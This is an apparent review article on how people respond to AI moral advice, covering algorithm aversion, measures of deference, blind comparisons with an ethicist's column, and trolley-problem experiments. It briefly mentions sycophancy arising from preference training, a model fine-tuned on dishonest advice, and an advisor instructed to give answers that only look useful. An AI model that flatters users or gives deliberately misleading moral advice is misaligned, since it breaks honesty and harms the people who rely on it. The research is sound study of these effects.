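# How People Respond to AI in Moral Decisions, and What Fine-Tuning Changes

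## How reliance on AI in moral choices is defined and measured

Reliance on AI in moral choices means letting an AI system's recommendation settle, or help settle, a question of right and wrong. Psychologists and experimental economists now study it mostly with large language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT that learn from vast amounts of text and reply in text. The questions can be everyday ones. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants in the UK a dilemma about someone who agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online and must choose between keeping the promise and taking the extra $100.

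Reliance on AI covers both acting on its advice and delegating to it. Advice is a recommendation that a person may accept or reject before deciding. Delegation is handing the decision itself to another person or to an AI. The seller can decide alone, ask ChatGPT for advice and then choose, or let an AI agent run the sale and pick the buyer. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) calls handing a decision to an AI "machine delegation" and notes that people already let software decide how to drive, where to invest and whom to hire.

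*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes users who repeatedly ask whether they are doing the right thing with their money, dating or careers, and then adopt the model's verdict as their own standard. Transcripts cannot show what these users would have done without the model, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Trust, aversion and appreciation

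Reliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that measures of trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on a system appropriately. For example, someone in a hurry may follow advice they only half believe, while someone who admires the adviser may not use its advice because they have already made up their mind.

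Trust ratings can overstate how much an AI adviser influences people's choices. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable gift with a chatbot or another participant. They rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human adviser, a large difference in psychology. But gifts averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no adviser, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

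Economists blur the terms a little because they often use "trust" to mean the behaviour. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments published mainly since 2020, explicitly treats acts such as taking advice, delegating or disclosing data as stand-ins for trust. Irlenbusch also warns that each act can have other causes. For example, people may delegate to escape blame.

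Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's when the algorithm's is at least as good. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a study of forecasting. Participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after watching both make the same mistake, and they then often chose the human forecaster even when they had seen the algorithm do better. Later writers used the term more broadly to mean a general dislike of algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that people in the control conditions of the 2015 experiments chose the algorithm more often than the human. Algorithm appreciation is that paper's term for giving an algorithm's judgment more weight than a human's.

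Irlenbusch's survey finds that people rely on AI selectively. They sometimes reject systems that would help them and sometimes follow systems that mislead them. Irlenbusch proposes asking whether reliance is calibrated, meaning matched to what the system can do and to the safeguards around it.

"At least as good" is easy to check for a forecast, because the event either happens or does not, but nobody can check it in the same way for moral advice, such as the advice about the uncle. A seller who would rather hear a friend's opinion than ChatGPT's may be making no mistake, and Irlenbusch accepts that resistance to AI can express a principle, for instance about human dignity. "Aversion" in a moral study is therefore best read as describing a preference, without implying that the preference is right or wrong.

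### Deferring and being convinced

Moral deference is adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, rather than because the adviser's reasons are convincing. Suppose ChatGPT recommends keeping the promise because the uncle's trust is worth more than $100. One seller considers this reason and agrees, while another keeps the promise only because ChatGPT said to, without weighing the reason. Both relied on the AI and kept the promise, but only the second seller deferred to it.

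Deferring to experts is normal in physics. Landes and colleagues observe that most people who believe in more than four phases of matter have taken a physicist's word for it. Many philosophers think morality is different. They argue that someone who adopts another person's moral conclusions does not grow in moral understanding and is in some way inauthentic. Other ethicists put more weight on the quality of the decision, so they consider it sensible to defer to a better judge. A person may also be moved partly by a reason and partly by who gave it.

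To distinguish deference from persuasion by reasons, researchers vary the reasons and hold the recommendation fixed. Landes and colleagues gave participants a recommendation to sell online, accompanied by plausible reasons, a neutral restatement of the case as padding, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated. The plausible reasons were no more persuasive than the padding, which the researchers interpret as people deferring to the recommendation unless the reasons are clearly absurd. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people given no reasons may think of obvious ones themselves, such as "you could use the extra $100."

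*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses adviser texts that vary the recommended decision independently of the values offered to support it. A participant can therefore read advice that recommends the decision they favor but bases it on values they reject.

### Putting a number on influence

Most experiments on advice follow what researchers call the judge-advisor design. A person gives a first answer, sees advice and gives a final answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, compare the usual measures. Agreement counts how often the final answer matches the advice, and so credits the AI with everyone who agreed with it from the start. Switch fraction counts how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice is finer, because it records how far a person moved:

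weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then told everyone that an adviser had estimated 163 pounds. If someone first guessed 143, staying there would put a weight of 0 on the advice, and moving to 163 would put a weight of 1 on it. A final guess of 152 would cover 9 of the 20 pounds between the first guess and the advice, for a weight of 0.45. This was the average among participants who believed the estimate came from an algorithm. Among those who believed it came from other people, the average was 0.30, equivalent to a final guess of 149 in this example.

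The ratio can fall below 0 or above 1. Someone who goes from 143 to 139 has moved away from the advice and scores −0.2. Someone who goes from 143 to 168 has overshot it and scores 1.25. Logg and colleagues reset such values to 0 or 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio also causes problems when the first answer is already close to the advice. A person who starts at 162 and ends at 165, for example, scores 3 after changing their answer by only three pounds. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

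In estimation tasks, a person who wants to be accurate and hears from one randomly chosen other person should usually average the two answers, giving the other person's answer a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the other person's answer. This benchmark works because two people's errors partly cancel around a true value, so it doesn't establish how far to move on a question of right and wrong.

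The formula can be applied to moral choices only when both the answer and the advice are numbers. A donor who first plans to give £20, hears £36 suggested and gives £28 has a weight of 0.5. But in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot named a sum in only 64 percent of conversations and the human advisers in 33 percent, so the weight can't be calculated for the rest. In the laptop dilemma, participants answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one), but the advice was a paragraph with no position on the slider. One could assume that advice to sell online means −50, in which case moving from 30 to 10 would be a weight of 0.25, but the result depends heavily on that assumption.

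Moral studies tend to report either how many points participants' ratings move or whether their judgments reverse. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, report both, using a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). The choice of measure matters because a one-point move from 4 to 3 reverses a participant's judgment, while a two-point move from 6 to 4 does not.

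Some experiments measure influence by comparing groups, without asking participants for an answer before they see the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) uses the share of people who endorse a sacrifice after reading advice. Answering first could make people less willing to change their minds, but without a first answer, researchers can't tell which individuals changed theirs. If the experiment compares only advice for an action with advice against it, researchers also can't tell which advice caused a difference between the groups. Adding a group that receives no advice solves that second problem.

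### Why over-reliance is hard to score

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A researcher can count both kinds of error when the advice is about a medical scan with a known diagnosis. In the laptop dilemma, the researcher would first have to decide whether a casual promise to an uncle outweighs $100, and the experiment asks participants that question because people disagree about it.

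Ibrahim and colleagues see the same gap for ethical judgments and life choices in general. They propose judging reliance by what happens afterwards rather than by the AI's output, and calling it over-reliance when a person relies on the model and doesn't get the outcome they wanted. This helps with career decisions but is less useful for moral ones. A seller who wanted the money, took the AI's advice to break the promise and got $300 has achieved their goal, so this measure would count the reliance as appropriate regardless of how it affected the uncle.

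Researchers can partly get around the lack of an agreed right answer in two ways. They can give people advice that almost everyone would call bad, such as encouragement to lie for money or the argument from sentient laptops, and see who follows it. Or they can give opposite advice to two similar groups. If "keep the promise" and "take the $300" each sway people, and at most one is right, then some people were swayed the wrong way. This comparison can show that some reliance was misplaced without identifying which group it was in, but it can't show how much was misplaced.

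### The tasks and what they can show

Sacrificial dilemmas are the oldest tool in this literature. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. A utilitarian judges acts by their total consequences and so accepts one death to prevent five in both cases. A deontologist judges acts by rules and duties, and may hold that using a man's body to stop the trolley is wrong even if it saves more lives. Most people accept the sacrifice in the switch dilemma but reject it in the footbridge dilemma.

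These cases are useful because they put the two kinds of judgment in direct conflict, and because researchers know roughly how people answer them without advice. But hardly anyone will ever face one, and nobody in the experiment has to act. Tamura and colleagues say it remains to be examined whether their results carry over to everyday dilemmas.

Everyday dilemmas are closer to what people would ask a chatbot. The laptop case comes from an existing set, the Everyday Moral Conflict Situations scale, which also includes skipping a birthday party to see a favourite band. These cases mostly oppose self-interest to someone else's interest, so they do not test whether a person leans utilitarian or deontological. Findings from them are therefore weak evidence about dilemmas that do, and vice versa. In one of the experiments by Landes and colleagues, first answers averaged about 25 on the altruistic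 side of the slider, which left three times as much room to move towards selfishness as away from it. Judging what somebody should do with a laptop also has no consequences for the participant.

In paid games, honesty can cost participants money. In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, paid from £0.50 for a reported one to £3 for a reported six, with one participant in ten drawn for payment. Researchers can't tell whether an individual lied, but honest reports average 3.5 over a large group, so they can measure lying by how far the group's average exceeds that. Unlike most tasks in this field, this one has a right answer, which is to report the actual roll. Köbis and colleagues cite evidence that it also predicts behaviour outside the laboratory, including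 fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. The task doesn't capture moral difficulty, because participants know what honesty requires and lying costs only the researchers money.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. A donation task replaces the other player with a charity. Maier and colleagues entered each participant in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split it with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Donating can cost participants money and there is no agreed right answer, so this is the closest of the paid tasks to an ordinary moral decision. However, participants give up money only if they win, and people may be more generous with money they will probably never receive.

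A task does not involve a moral choice just because participants can earn money from it. The people guessing weights from a photograph could also win money, and much of what researchers know about betrayal and loss in dealings with AI comes from similar investment or performance tasks.

### Three kinds of tuning

Many studies examine whether people respond differently to an AI "tuned" in a particular moral direction. "Tuning" can refer to very different procedures, and distinguishing them requires a rough idea of how language models are made.

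In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers have the model predict each next word in a large body of text. They adjust its parameters (the stored numbers that determine its output) to make the correct word slightly more likely. GPT-J, the open model that Leib and colleagues used, has six billion parameters and was pretrained on about 825 gigabytes of text. After pretraining, a model is good at continuing a text but has not yet been trained to give advice.

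Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or preferences, which changes its parameters again. Developers can train the model to produce replies similar to examples of the kind they want. They can also have people or another model compare candidate replies and choose the better one, then train the model to make replies like it more likely. This preference training can have the side effect of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its replies less accurate or candid. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work suggesting that training on human feedback can amplify sycophancy.

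A system instruction is text placed before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It steers the model's behaviour without changing its parameters, so removing the instruction also removes its effect.

Experiments on moral advice accordingly contain three kinds of tuning:

- Tuning by training changes the model's parameters. Leib and colleagues trained GPT-J separately on honest and on dishonest advice that people had written about the die-roll task, and then showed participants the text it produced.
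- Tuning by instruction changes only the text the model receives. Maier and colleagues told their chatbot about the lottery, gave an example and asked it to stay on topic. Their instruction contained nothing about being generous or agreeable.
- Tuning by description changes only what participants believe. The researchers tell them that an adviser had a certain training or purpose, whether or not any such training took place.

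Landes and colleagues told participants that their ratings would help fine-tune an experimental model called AdviceAI. But AdviceAI was GPT-4o, a standard OpenAI model, and the researchers had instructed it to give either very useful advice or advice that only looked useful.

If people warm to an adviser because it is labelled as sharing their values, the result shows only the effect of the label. A model actually trained in those values might not come across that way in conversation. Testing a model on its own also doesn't establish what it will tell users. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question directly to their chatbot, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation with people who had their own plans for the money, it suggested donating an average of £36.70, almost exactly what the human advisers proposed.

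## What people say about machines making moral decisions

In surveys, most people want humans to make decisions with serious consequences. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, typically involving serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred a human decision-maker to an algorithm.

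When people read moral advice without knowing who wrote it, they often rate a language model's advice as highly as a human expert's, and sometimes higher. This is compatible with objections to machines making moral decisions, since someone can object to an adviser and still like the advice. But it matters a great deal what participants in each experiment were told about the source.

### From forecasting errors to moral decisions

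In the 2015 forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people turned against the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Seeing mistakes is a weaker explanation for objections to machines making moral decisions, because many participants in moral studies object from the start, usually without having seen the machine make any.

Bigman and Gray documented this objection in 2018 in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Their work covered decisions in transport, parole and healthcare, according to *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025). The 2018 work predates ChatGPT, so its participants were not thinking of a program that could discuss a dilemma with them.

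Bigman and Gray traced the aversion to beliefs about the machine's mind. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, the capacity to think and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. The explanation then runs as follows:

1. People credit machines with some agency but very little experience.
2. They assume that a moral judge needs both. Someone deciding whether a patient should risk an operation has to work out the likely results, and also has to grasp what pain or loss would mean to the patient.
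3. A machine therefore seems to lack part of what the job requires, however well it calculates.

*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* links people's reluctance to entrust AI with moral decisions to the perception that it cannot fully think or feel. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, a control group gave an AI an average rating of 2.76 for agency and only 1.23 for experience. If that perception causes the reluctance, people should be less reluctant when they see more of a mind in the machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* cites Bigman and Gray for that result in medical and military decisions.

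Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) argue instead that people object to algorithms making moral trade-offs because they expect algorithms to consider only consequences. On this view, people object to how the machine will decide, regardless of whether it can feel. The two explanations overlap, because people might expect a machine without feelings to consider only the number of lives saved. But they lead to different predictions when a machine refuses to sacrifice one person for several others. If people object only because they expect machines to count lives, they should accept that machine about as readily as a human who refuses.

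### The same advice from a human and from an AI

Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the UK, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The researchers wrote all the advice themselves and told participants that it came either from a human expert with extensive training or from an artificial adviser built on the latest machine learning. The studies therefore test reactions to a description of an AI.

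The first study, with 1,008 participants, used four dilemmas in which one death saves several people. In two, the death is the means of saving the others. For example, a man hiding from enemy soldiers must decide whether to smother a baby whose crying will give everyone away. In the other two, the death is a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room of patients into a room with one soldier in it. Participants gave their own answer and then read an adviser's. The utilitarian adviser recommended the sacrifice, and the non-utilitarian one rejected it.

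Participants trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and said they would blame a person more for following its advice. The second study, with 1,030 participants, replicated all three differences. Its gap in trust had a standardised coefficient of 0.29, close to the 0.3 that the researchers treat as small to medium. Participants still tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale, so they did not generally distrust it.

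Trust also depended on the content of the advice. When the death was the means of saving the others, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones, whether human or AI. When the death was a side effect, they trusted utilitarian advisers more, but about 70 percent of them had endorsed the sacrifice in those cases themselves. Myers and Everett therefore adjusted for how far each participant agreed with the advice. Agreement strongly predicted trust, but after the adjustment participants trusted non-utilitarian advisers more in both types of dilemma.

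The second study added dilemmas about helping people impartially. In one, an engineer called Janet must choose between spending a week building houses for charity and spending it with her lonely, housebound mother. Participants again trusted the utilitarian adviser less, but here the difference disappeared after adjusting for whether they agreed with the advice. Most thought Janet should stay with her mother, and they trusted the adviser less for disagreeing. In dilemmas about killing, participants still trusted utilitarian advisers less after the adjustment, and the difference was larger for human advisers than for AI ones.

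One reason may be that people expect an AI to be utilitarian. Participants in the second study were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. The last two studies also tested this expectation, by describing advisers' answers and asking participants to guess which adviser was the AI.

In a study with 189 participants, Myers and Everett changed the baby dilemma in two ways. In one version, the man would use a pillow instead of his hand, which they considered morally irrelevant. In the other, the death would save 100 people instead of five, which they considered relevant. One adviser always rejected the sacrifice, one accepted it only when it would save 100 people, and one accepted it only when the man would use a pillow. Participants thought this last adviser was the most likely to be an AI, which suggested that they expect machines to be erratic. But the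 study did not include an adviser who always favoured the sacrifice.

The final study, with 377 participants, added a fourth adviser and used a new case, in which a gunman tells an employee to kill a random colleague or let a bomb kill everyone else. The consistent utilitarian was picked as most likely to be an AI by 48.5 percent of participants, about twice the share expected from guessing. The largest share, 38.2 percent, picked the consistent non-utilitarian as most likely to be human. Participants trusted that adviser most and the erratic one least. They trusted an adviser that changed its answer when 1,000 lives were at stake about as much as the consistent utilitarian.

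These results only partly fit Dietvorst and Bartels's rival explanation. People do expect machines to decide by counting lives, and they dislike advisers who recommend killing on that basis. But participants trusted the AI less than the human adviser even when it advised against the sacrifice, and the size of this gap did not reliably depend on the advice. Defenders of the rival explanation could reply that a single refusal doesn't change what people expect next time. In support of this, participants who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with it again than those who agreed with a human's, as if they thought the AI had been right by luck. The studies did not measure whether participants thought the advisers could feel, so it is unclear how much of the remaining aversion comes from beliefs about the machine's mind.

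### Where the objection weakens

People's aversion depends on the job they imagine the machine doing. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish making a moral decision from moral compliance, which means upholding rules that someone else has set. For example, an AI in a compliance role checks suppliers against a rule that forbids forced labour, but doesn't decide whether forced labour is wrong.

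In their first four experiments, participants read about a company that had appointed either an AI or a human to check its ethical standards, then rated the company. People were somewhat more interested in buying running shoes when the checker was an AI (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale), and Australian students responded similarly to milk and T-shirts. The difference was larger for a bank, which scored 5.24 with an AI checker and 4.21 with a human one. Participants also suspected the bank's AI of fewer ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36 for the human).

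Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people favour AI in this role because they think it has nothing to gain from bending the rules. In their most direct test of that idea, they told some participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put profit ahead of ethics. They predicted that this would remove the AI's advantage, but buying intentions fell equally for both. Even after reading this, participants still suspected the human of worse motives than the AI. Because the experiment didn't make suspicion of the two equal, it neither confirms nor refutes the explanation.

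The scenarios also favoured the machine, because the researchers deliberately described a conflict between ethics and profit and, in these experiments, made the human checker a company executive. Their fifth experiment left out the executive and asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale where 100 meant complete preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing rules, which put the AI roughly level with the human but not ahead, and 34.5 when the job was to decide what the rules should be.

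Participants' reasons differed in the same direction. In the compliance group, 35 percent mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent in the decision-making group. In 33 percent of answers about compliance and 52 percent of answers about decision-making, participants said that moral questions need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex. This second reason resembles the mind-perception account, and participants evidently gave it less weight when the moral thinking had already been done.

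Acceptance may also depend on how clear the moral norm is. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments on refusing to help a colleague who has behaved selfishly towards others, an act that people are reluctant to call good or bad. In the first, participants read a verdict from either a human or an AI manager and were equally willing to accept both. In the second, they compared opposing verdicts from a human and an AI. They preferred the AI's verdict when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, but showed no preference when the verdicts were reversed.

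The researchers suggest that a human who approves of the refusal may seem to be endorsing revenge, while an AI seems only to be applying a rule, but they did not measure what motives participants inferred. Because the preference appeared in one combination and not in the reverse, it is weak evidence for any general rule about ambiguous norms. It is still evidence against the idea that people dislike machine judgment in all cases.

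### Reading advice without knowing who wrote it

All the studies so far told participants when a machine was involved. Blind comparisons remove that information and have people judge the words alone.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. They had GPT-4 answer the same questions, giving it one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style. Participants who saw both answers without labels chose the one they found more useful. Lay participants chose the AI's answer 59.6 percent of the time. MBA students chose it 51.3 percent of the time, and a panel of experts, made up of academics and clergy, chose it 55.5 percent of the time. Neither of these last two figures differed reliably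 from an even split, and only 11 experts took part in this comparison.

Other participants saw one answer at a time and rated its usefulness. They rated Appiah and GPT-4 almost equally, so the lay preference for the AI is slight and appears when people compare the answers side by side. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to the "cultural average" it had found through its training. If he is right, readers preferred the AI's advice partly because it was agreeable and familiar.

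*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared Appiah's advice with that of a later model, GPT-4o. Scientific American reports that 900 evaluators rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the comparison covered 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only measure on which the model did not lead. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of these columns may have been published before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have learned from Appiah's own answers. In their own study, they avoided this problem by using columns published after GPT-4's release.

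The human competition was weaker in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by seeing whether people can tell its answers from a human's. The researchers collected explanations from 68 undergraduates of why ten acts, from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. They paired each of the best explanations with GPT-4's first attempt. These texts judge other people's conduct, so they are not quite advice.

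The 286 American participants were not told at first that a computer had written any of the explanations, and only seven guessed it. They agreed more with GPT-4's explanations than with the human-written ones, and rated their author as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous. They rated the two sources as equally compassionate, so they did not notice any lack of feeling in GPT-4's text, even though people may believe that machines cannot feel.

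GPT-4's explanations were also longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content are hard to separate, because readers infer the quality of a thought partly from its wording. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but also note that participants judged the advice and its delivery together. People's preference for a text in a blind comparison therefore doesn't show that the moral reasoning behind it is better.

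### Disliking the source and disliking the content

To isolate dislike of the source, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only what people know about the author. Meincke and colleagues did this in a second experiment with the same columns, splitting 642 participants into three groups.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Share of choices favouring the human |
|---|---|---|
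| The dilemma only | Receiving advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with the authors named | Which answer was more useful | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without names | Which answer was more useful | 46.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the labels. Naming the authors moved about seven percentage points of choices from the AI to the human, the cleanest estimate here of dislike for the source. The drop from 72.6 to 53.2 percent is much larger. Meincke and colleagues had predicted that seeing good advice would win people over, but the two groups also answered different questions. The first said whom they would like to hear from, while the second judged which text was more useful. Someone could consistently want a human adviser and still think the chatbot wrote the better answer, so part of the drop may come from the change in wording.

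In four of the 20 dilemmas, however, seeing the answers made people less favourable to the AI. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, and Appiah had given clear instructions where GPT-4 was more abstract. People can therefore also view the AI less favourably because they dislike what it says.

Studies of general advice find a similar effect of labels. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants who knew that ChatGPT had written the advice they read rated it as less effective and less authentic than did participants who thought another online worker had written it. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports that labeling advice on social and personal problems as AI-written lowered people's opinion of the author but not of the advice. Neither study focused on moral questions, but together they suggest that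 an AI label lowers people's opinion of the author more consistently than their opinion of the text.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, measured both dislike of an answer's source and dislike of its content in the same people. They collected yes-or-no verdicts with short justifications for 60 scenarios from humans and from two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They then told 230 new participants that the answers came from both humans and AI. For each answer, participants guessed the source and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed the source correctly 64 percent of the time for one version and 71 percent for the other.

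Participants agreed more with human answers than AI answers on trivial matters, such as whether to wait for a sale before buying a computer, but more with AI answers on "personal" moral dilemmas, such as the footbridge case. On every type of question, they agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written. When the researchers shortened the AI's answers and added typing errors, participants found them harder to detect but still disagreed more with answers they suspected were the AI's.

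Nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so suspicion could have caused the disagreement or resulted from it. A participant who finds an answer cold or wrongheaded may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues raise a version of this possibility, suggesting that people who like an answer may credit it to a human to avoid the discomfort of siding with a machine. The labelled comparison by Meincke and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers decided who saw the names. It shows that the source itself matters, and that its effect is modest once people have the advice in front of them.

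### Ratings and behaviour

Participants in a study by Aharoni and colleagues preferred GPT-4's explanations but were not very willing to ask an AI for moral advice. After learning that a computer had written half of what they read, they rated their willingness at 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint. We can't tell from either answer whether they would consult a chatbot about a problem of their own, when it is free and available at midnight and the alternative may be an awkward talk with a friend.

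The participants in these studies also had nothing at stake, because they were rating advice meant for a newspaper reader or a fictional man in a cellar. Myers and Everett acknowledge that it is unclear whether their participants would use an artificial adviser if they had a real choice. Finding out requires experiments that track how people's own judgments change after advice, or that let them hand over a decision involving real money.

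## What people do when an AI gives them moral advice

People who would rather not take moral advice from an AI often change their judgments after reading it. In most experiments, their judgments shift about as much as when they believe a human wrote the same text. Researchers disagree about whether the AI's reasons persuade people or a recommendation alone is enough.

### ChatGPT and the trolley

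In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, as they report in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). They kept three answers for the sacrifice and three against. Each US participant read one of the six and then judged either the switch or the footbridge dilemma. Some participants believed the answer came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a human moral adviser.

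In both dilemmas, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice in favour of it than after reading advice against it. In the footbridge case, the difference was large enough to reverse the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference. In the footbridge case, the advice seemed to have somewhat less effect when attributed to ChatGPT, but that gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

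Afterwards, 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them may have been right, so Krügel and colleagues also compared the judgments participants said they would have made on their own. Participants were randomly assigned their advice, so these hypothetical judgments should have been about the same in every group. Instead, they leaned towards the advice each group had read, in most cases as strongly as the real judgments did. Fewer participants, 67 percent, thought other people would have made the same judgment without advice.

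Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show which side's arguments moved people. The analysis also covers only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The researchers had planned this restriction in advance, but it leaves out the people who paid least attention to the advice and were presumably least influenced by it.

ChatGPT's answers have also changed since 2022. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, published in 2025, found that its advice on these same two dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If the advice settles on one side, it pushes all users in the same direction, rather than some each way as inconsistent advice does.

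### Advice without an argument

The 2022 answers included arguments that Krügel and colleagues considered well phrased but not particularly deep. To test whether such arguments affected people's judgments, they ran a follow-up on the footbridge dilemma with 1,269 participants, which they circulated as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* and published in 2026 as *Justification optional*. Participants read a recommendation either alone or with a short justification, again attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser.

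Participants accepted moral advice as readily without a justification as with one. They did the same when they thought the adviser was human, so the result is not specific to chatbots.

The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. Both answers to the footbridge case are unpleasant, and more thinking doesn't change that. A recommendation lets people settle on an answer without working out which wrong is worse. Almost any recommendation will do for that purpose, whoever makes it and with or without an argument. Chatbots make advice more convenient because they will give it on nearly anything at any hour. The researchers conclude that users may need ethical as well as digital literacy, because knowing that a chatbot is unreliable won't protect people who never followed it for its reliability.

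This explanation is an inference. Neither the argument nor the adviser made a difference, so the researchers proposed a motive that depends on neither. If they are right, advice should influence people most when they find the decision hard, which an experiment can test.

### Everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues studied everyday dilemmas, such as the promised laptop, instead of trolley problems. In their first study, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice recommending either the selfish or the altruistic option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT in half of the conditions and to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy" in the other half.

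The direction of the advice shifted answers by about 13 points on the 100-point slider, but whether it was attributed to the philosopher or to ChatGPT had no reliable effect. Participants still rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100). They also rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic.

The study found no reliable effect, but with 189 participants, its published statistics are compatible with AI advice being around ten points more or less persuasive than human advice. The finding is more convincing alongside the larger trolley experiments, where the label also made little difference. Four studies in a dissertation by Wolff, covering sacrificial and everyday dilemmas, also found no meaningful gap between AI and human advisers.

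The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants first answered several dilemmas, including either the laptop case or one about a used car. They then tried either the useful version of AdviceAI or the one that only looked useful, asking it two questions of their own and reading its advice on another dilemma. The version that only looked useful often gave absurd answers. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

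Participants noticed. After two answers, they rated the useful version's quality at 38.0 and the absurd version's at −33.4, on a scale from −50 to 50. Then both groups returned to the laptop or the car and read the same sensible paragraph of advice from the first study. These are the average changes from their first answers, worked out from the published coefficients, with positive numbers meaning a move towards altruism:

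| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Change after altruistic advice | Change after selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Often absurd | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The adviser that had just recommended interpretive dance persuaded participants at least as much as the good adviser did, even though they said they were less willing to follow its advice.

Landes and colleagues report an average change of 18.5 points. That average counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who moved away from the advice and people who just put the slider somewhere else the second time. The signed changes in the table measure persuasion better. They may still overstate how persuasive AI advice is in general, because the researchers chose these two dilemmas from the three out of six where AI-labelled advice had reliably worked before.

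### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

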